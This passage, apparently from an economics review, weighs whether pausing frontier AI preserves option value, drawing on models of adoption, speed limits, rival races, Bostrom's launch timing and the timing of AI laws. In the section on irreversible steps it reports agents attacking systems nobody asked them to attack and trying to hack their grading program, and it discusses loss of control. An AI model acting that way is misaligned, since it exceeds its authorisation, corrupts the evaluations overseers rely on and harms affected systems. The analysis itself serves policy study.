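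In one example, the best available AI starts at a quality of 1, and the firm expects it to reach 1.8 by the second period. If an installed system would capture 20 percent of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and installing now −0.098. If it would capture 80 percent, installing now is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. If expected quality is instead 2.4 and the system would capture 20 percent, the pilot's value rises to 0.726, while installing now is worth 0.016. Faster progress makes AI more valuable to the firm but makes committing to today's version less attractive relative to a pilot. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI and business software, presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

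This resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that faster growth can slow adoption, but the firm worries that its system will become obsolete, while their planner worries about damage that grows with the technology's abilities. The firm's pilot also builds skill within the firm and doesn't test whether AI harms anyone else.

A firm's sunk cost and a society's irreversible harm enter the decision rule in the same way, because the decision-maker can't undo either after bad news. But the firm chose to take the risk, can shut down a system that performs badly, and loses only what it paid. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the harm in a sector that cannot switch back continues indefinitely and grows with the technology, and much of it may fall on people who had no say in the technology's adoption.

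A firm can also learn while others take the risk. In Tewari's model, AI keeps improving whether or not the firm buys it, so waiting reliably brings information. Society as a whole has no one else to learn from when the evidence comes only from widespread use. So firms' good reasons to wait don't show that society should wait too, and we can't rely on firms' caution to protect everyone else.

### Combining the two kinds of learning

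Later papers extend these models but don't test them against data. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by deployment in one model. A firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back. Both time and scale reveal whether the technology is dangerous, and some side effects may show up only after enough of both. The firm is more willing than society to take risks because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

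The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case. They find that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as its own information improves. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge. The firm may always go more slowly. Because the firm is less cautious than society, any reason it has to hold back would be good enough for society too, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the firm has seen.

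*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, recommends a fixed fee for risky research and a hard limit on experimentation. The 2026 version of the policy lets the limit change over time, and it is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the limit should be. If the regulator expects to learn mostly through deployment, the limit could be high from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

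Delay can also give researchers time to make AI less dangerous, which is a separate benefit from learning whether it is dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive safety research must be for this to work. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is a different economist from Joshua Gans.) In the model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how late any advance in AI arrives. The paper uses a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

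The most capable model in this scenario has about 57 times the risk the cap allows, so safety research must halve the risk almost six times. That would take at least 17.2 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. With delay limited to 12 months, the developer has 30 months in total, and development also needs time and computing power. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the developer cannot keep to both the risk cap and the delay limit.

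One policy in the model first puts all computing power into safety, then follows the full-speed development path, with spare computing power still going to safety. At the lowest productivity at which this policy meets both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, so a regulator would have to make these promises before knowing whether it could keep them.

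## Would pausing frontier AI preserve a valuable option?

Most of the models so far give a single planner or regulator control over how fast AI spreads. A pause on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, would instead have to hold among several companies and at least two governments. The option-value argument for such a pause has four premises:

1. The next step could do something that nobody can undo.
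2. Useful information about the danger will arrive during the wait.
3. The option survives the wait, so society can still take the step later or refuse it.
4. Delay costs less than the information is worth.

Most people who invoke option value by name are economists or effective altruists, who belong to a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *Option Value*, an introductory guide on the movement's forum, notes that effective altruists have used the term in arguments about existential risk and even careers, but rarely with a precise meaning.

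The option-value argument is for people who think AI is probably worth having but might be a disaster. Campaigners for a ban don't need it, because they already think the net present value is negative. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, want a global ban on advanced AI because they regard superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as almost certain doom.

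### An illustration with rivals

Traeger's example, in which a project costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, assumes that waiting will reveal the payoff and that nobody else can build the project in the meantime. Both assumptions may be false for AI, so the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, drops them.

Let q be the chance of learning the truth during the wait, p the chance that a rival deploys anyway, and L the loss in the bad case. The gain in the good case is L + 2, which keeps the net present value at 1. If the truth comes out and no rival has deployed, the decision-maker goes ahead only in the good case. Otherwise everyone faces the original gamble one period late. Waiting is therefore better than acting now if

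β(1 + q(1 − p)L/2) > 1.

| Chance of learning (q) | Chance a rival deploys (p) | Loss in the bad case (L) | Wait if β exceeds | Longest worthwhile wait at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.87 | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.43 | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.82 | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.79 | 5 years |
| Any | 1 | Any | 1 | None |

The first row is Traeger's original case. In the second, doubtful learning and a likely rival remove most of the reason to wait, but in the third, a larger possible loss more than restores it. The last column holds q and p fixed, although a longer wait would probably raise both.

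### Steps that can and cannot be undone

A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it after bad news, so preserving the option gives little reason to delay the launch. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, and neither can loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

Training a model can have irreversible effects even if the developer keeps it private and can delete it, because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a lasting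 network of hijacked machines.

A pause doesn't have to stop the steps that are easy to reverse. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a mutual pause explains that the United States and China would slow the training of new models while people kept using existing ones. Gans considers learning from deployment a reason to adopt AI faster. That learning would continue during such a pause, but only about existing models.

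### What would people learn, and how soon?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers very little, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

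The claim that a pause would preserve a valuable option is partly about learning and partly about making AI safer. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls these risk evaluation and safety progress. He adds capability restraint, the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Quasi-option value comes from risk evaluation, but only if there is enough restraint to act on the results.

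One objection is that the decisive evidence may not come from today's models. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, titled a 2026 *Time* essay "We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late." If he is right, q is low for any wait that ends before the dangerous step.

Others conclude that we should save the pause for later, when there are more advanced models to study. *AI pause*, an essay arguing for stopping as soon as possible, replies that nobody can stop at the exact moment when stopping becomes important. It also predicts that one pause will make the next easier to get.

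A larger disagreement is about how long the learning would take. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants to slow down. One of his proposals is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period.

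The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, or make it reliably do what people intend. The group also estimates from its model that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by only three and a half to five months.

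Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar answer from the same group's model. They explain that the delay is short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A delay of about four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, though the waiting period is only one of the five principles he proposes for legislation.

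A short wait can still be worthwhile because discounting reduces the payoff so little. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, β is still 0.988 after 90 days. With p at 0.4 and L at 9, as in the illustration, the wait is justified if the chance of learning the answer in that time is above half a percent. The same reasoning would then justify another 90 days, and another, for as long as the chance stays above that level. If the AI Futures Project is right about how slowly the answers will come, this reasoning would therefore support a long wait.

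### Would rivals use up the option?

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are speeding up AI development when the standard theory of investment under uncertainty implies they should wait. In his model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe caused by either state would ruin both.

In simplified form, let V be what the first state to deploy gains after costs, S what the second gets, and D the expected cost of ruin. Going first is worth V − D and going second is worth S − D, so D cancels out and the difference is V − S. Each state would rather go first even when V − D is negative, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Smaller disasters don't deter them either, because the gain from going first remains.

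Waiting becomes valuable again if second place is worth more, or if whoever deploys bears enough of the losses from ruin, for example through legal liability.

But the cancellation depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the other state does. Suppose V is 8, S is 0 and D is 50. Going first is worth −42 and going second −50, but each state gets 0 if both wait. A state that trusted its rival to wait would have no reason to break the pause. The model is therefore a strong argument against pausing if no rival will follow, but it is an equally strong reason to find out whether rivals would.

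Tan also describes "benevolent preemption", where a developer races because it thinks its rivals are less careful. In the illustration with p at 0.4 and L at 9, waiting is worth 2.35β. If the rival's version has a 75 percent chance of going badly instead of 50 percent, that falls to 0.35β, and acting now is better at any discount factor. This reasoning is easy to abuse, since Tan attributes it to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and they can't all be the most careful.

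Much of the argument in late 2026 was about whether one company should stop if others might not. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander, a blogger widely read by people worried about AI, attacked the view that companies, employees and countries must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" with no plan for what happens if the race continues. His first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A.

If that fails, Alexander wants the most safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their lead over everyone else lasts. They would do this at the last possible moment and use the time to work on alignment with AI on the brink of superintelligence. He calls this Plan C. In his view, a company that stops today gives up the lead that Plan C needs.

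Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that there is a better version of a unilateral pause, in which a leading company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its competitors don't stop too. Irving concedes that it may be hard to get a company to promise this. The company would have to use ambiguous evidence to decide whether others were following, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

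In option terms, a six-month lead is six months in which p is close to zero. Alexander wants to use those months when research will teach the most about alignment. Irving's company would use some of them early and would first learn whether anyone else will stop. That is information too, and the company gives up little to get it because it can restart. However, if the others carry on, it has less of its lead left for Plan C.

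The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's best point. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop will improve the odds even under Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), objects that Plan C is the same as accelerating in practice, because each company that believes it is the good one has to build powerful AI first.

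In a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander replied that he wants a mutual pause first and a pause among the safest companies second. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree. He and Irving both want a pause that others join, and disagree mainly about whether to stop before knowing that others will join.

Governments face the same choice. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. He would have it resume only if negotiations fail, and even then go as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

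### Could AI development start again?

A pause could also destroy the option by becoming permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that short-run progress in AI depends on investment, which depends on momentum. Restarting would be difficult once investors became afraid, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or interest. The essay treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

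Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes a political version of this worry. Governments banned human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift those bans.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that AI development would never restart after a pause, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares someone with this worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

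Her reply is convincing about the technology but less so about the timing. An investment slump could last for years, but not forever, and a delay that nobody chose still does harm. In the illustration, with q at 0.5, p at 0.4 and β at 0.9, waiting is still right when L is 9 even if a pause that holds has a 60 percent chance of never ending. When L is 1, a chance of just over 5 percent is enough to make waiting wrong.

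The objections that rivals will deploy anyway and that a pause could become permanent weaken each other. If rivals will deploy anyway, the world will still have the technology, although the country that paused may fall behind. A permanent halt is a serious danger only if the pause binds nearly everyone.

### What does delay cost?

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, argues that delay could lead to many deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing it to a risky operation for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The patient might get a better surgeon by waiting, but could also die before the operation.

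In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, assuming superintelligence lowers their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old and keeps it there. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If successful AI would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

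Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a successful launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, and k the rate at which the risk falls. If k is constant and all years of life count equally, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Until then, another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. Bostrom's life expectancies give m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50 percent.

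| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

This reproduces Bostrom's finding that the best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In most of his cases the best delay is under ten years. Giving future years less weight usually lengthens the best delay, because the centuries of extra life that AI could bring then count for less.

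For many settings, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The timing he recommends is closer to Alexander's Plan C than to Lifland's immediate halt.

These results count only people who are already alive. Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that very long delays can be best if future generations count too and delay lowers the risk of extinction. The calculation also assumes that the risk falls on a known schedule, so it includes the value of safety research but leaves out quasi-option value, which would be a further reason to wait.

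Still, anyone arguing for a pause has to account for the people who would die during it. A death rate of 1/40 a year lowers β to about 0.78 after ten years, even with no other discounting. In the illustration with q = 0.5 and p = 0.4, that β is too low to justify waiting when L = 1 but easily high enough when L = 9.

### Should governments wait before passing AI laws?

Opponents of AI regulation use the same theory to argue for delaying laws instead. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compared passing a law to making an investment, because a legislature can't recover the costs of making a law that turns out to be useless. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applied the idea to AI bills and argued that a government that rewrites its rules for each new invention risks getting them wrong. According to an article in the National Law Review, special interests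 and legislators' concern for their reputations also make laws very hard to repeal.

This is Pindyck's sunk cost of policy, a legitimate reason to wait. But it leaves out his sunk benefit, the irreversible harm that an early law might avert. Kristian Stout, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), argues that because AI has so many uses, a regulatory mistake can spread through the whole economy, and that the best response to uncertainty is often to wait for more information. He notes that regulating too little can be such a mistake, as can regulating too much, which weakens the case for waiting. The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* also warns that waiting for a single comprehensive law poses serious risks.

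As with Pindyck's pollutants, the choice between the two arguments depends partly on whether the law or the harm is harder to undo, and partly on whether the government will still be able to act once it knows more. The National Law Review's main example is a set of laws on the use of people's likenesses. A bad rule there could restrict speech for years, while a legislature that waits can still act against new deepfakes later, so waiting may well be wise. A rule on publishing the weights of a dangerous model is different because legislators can set the rule to expire but can't recall copies of the weights once they are published.

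Some laws also produce information. If a company has to admit outside evaluators and report incidents, the government learns more before its next decision, and it can easily repeal the requirement. *Radical Optionality* applies this idea by proposing that governments avoid heavy regulation now but build the expertise and legal authority to regulate well if it becomes clear that they must. Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI considers this approach compatible with making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Such liability is one of the things that would restore the value of waiting in Tan's race.

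This middle way suits dangers whose warning signs are clear while there is still time to legislate. If the important answers come after that, as Irving fears, a government that waits until the need is clear will act too late.
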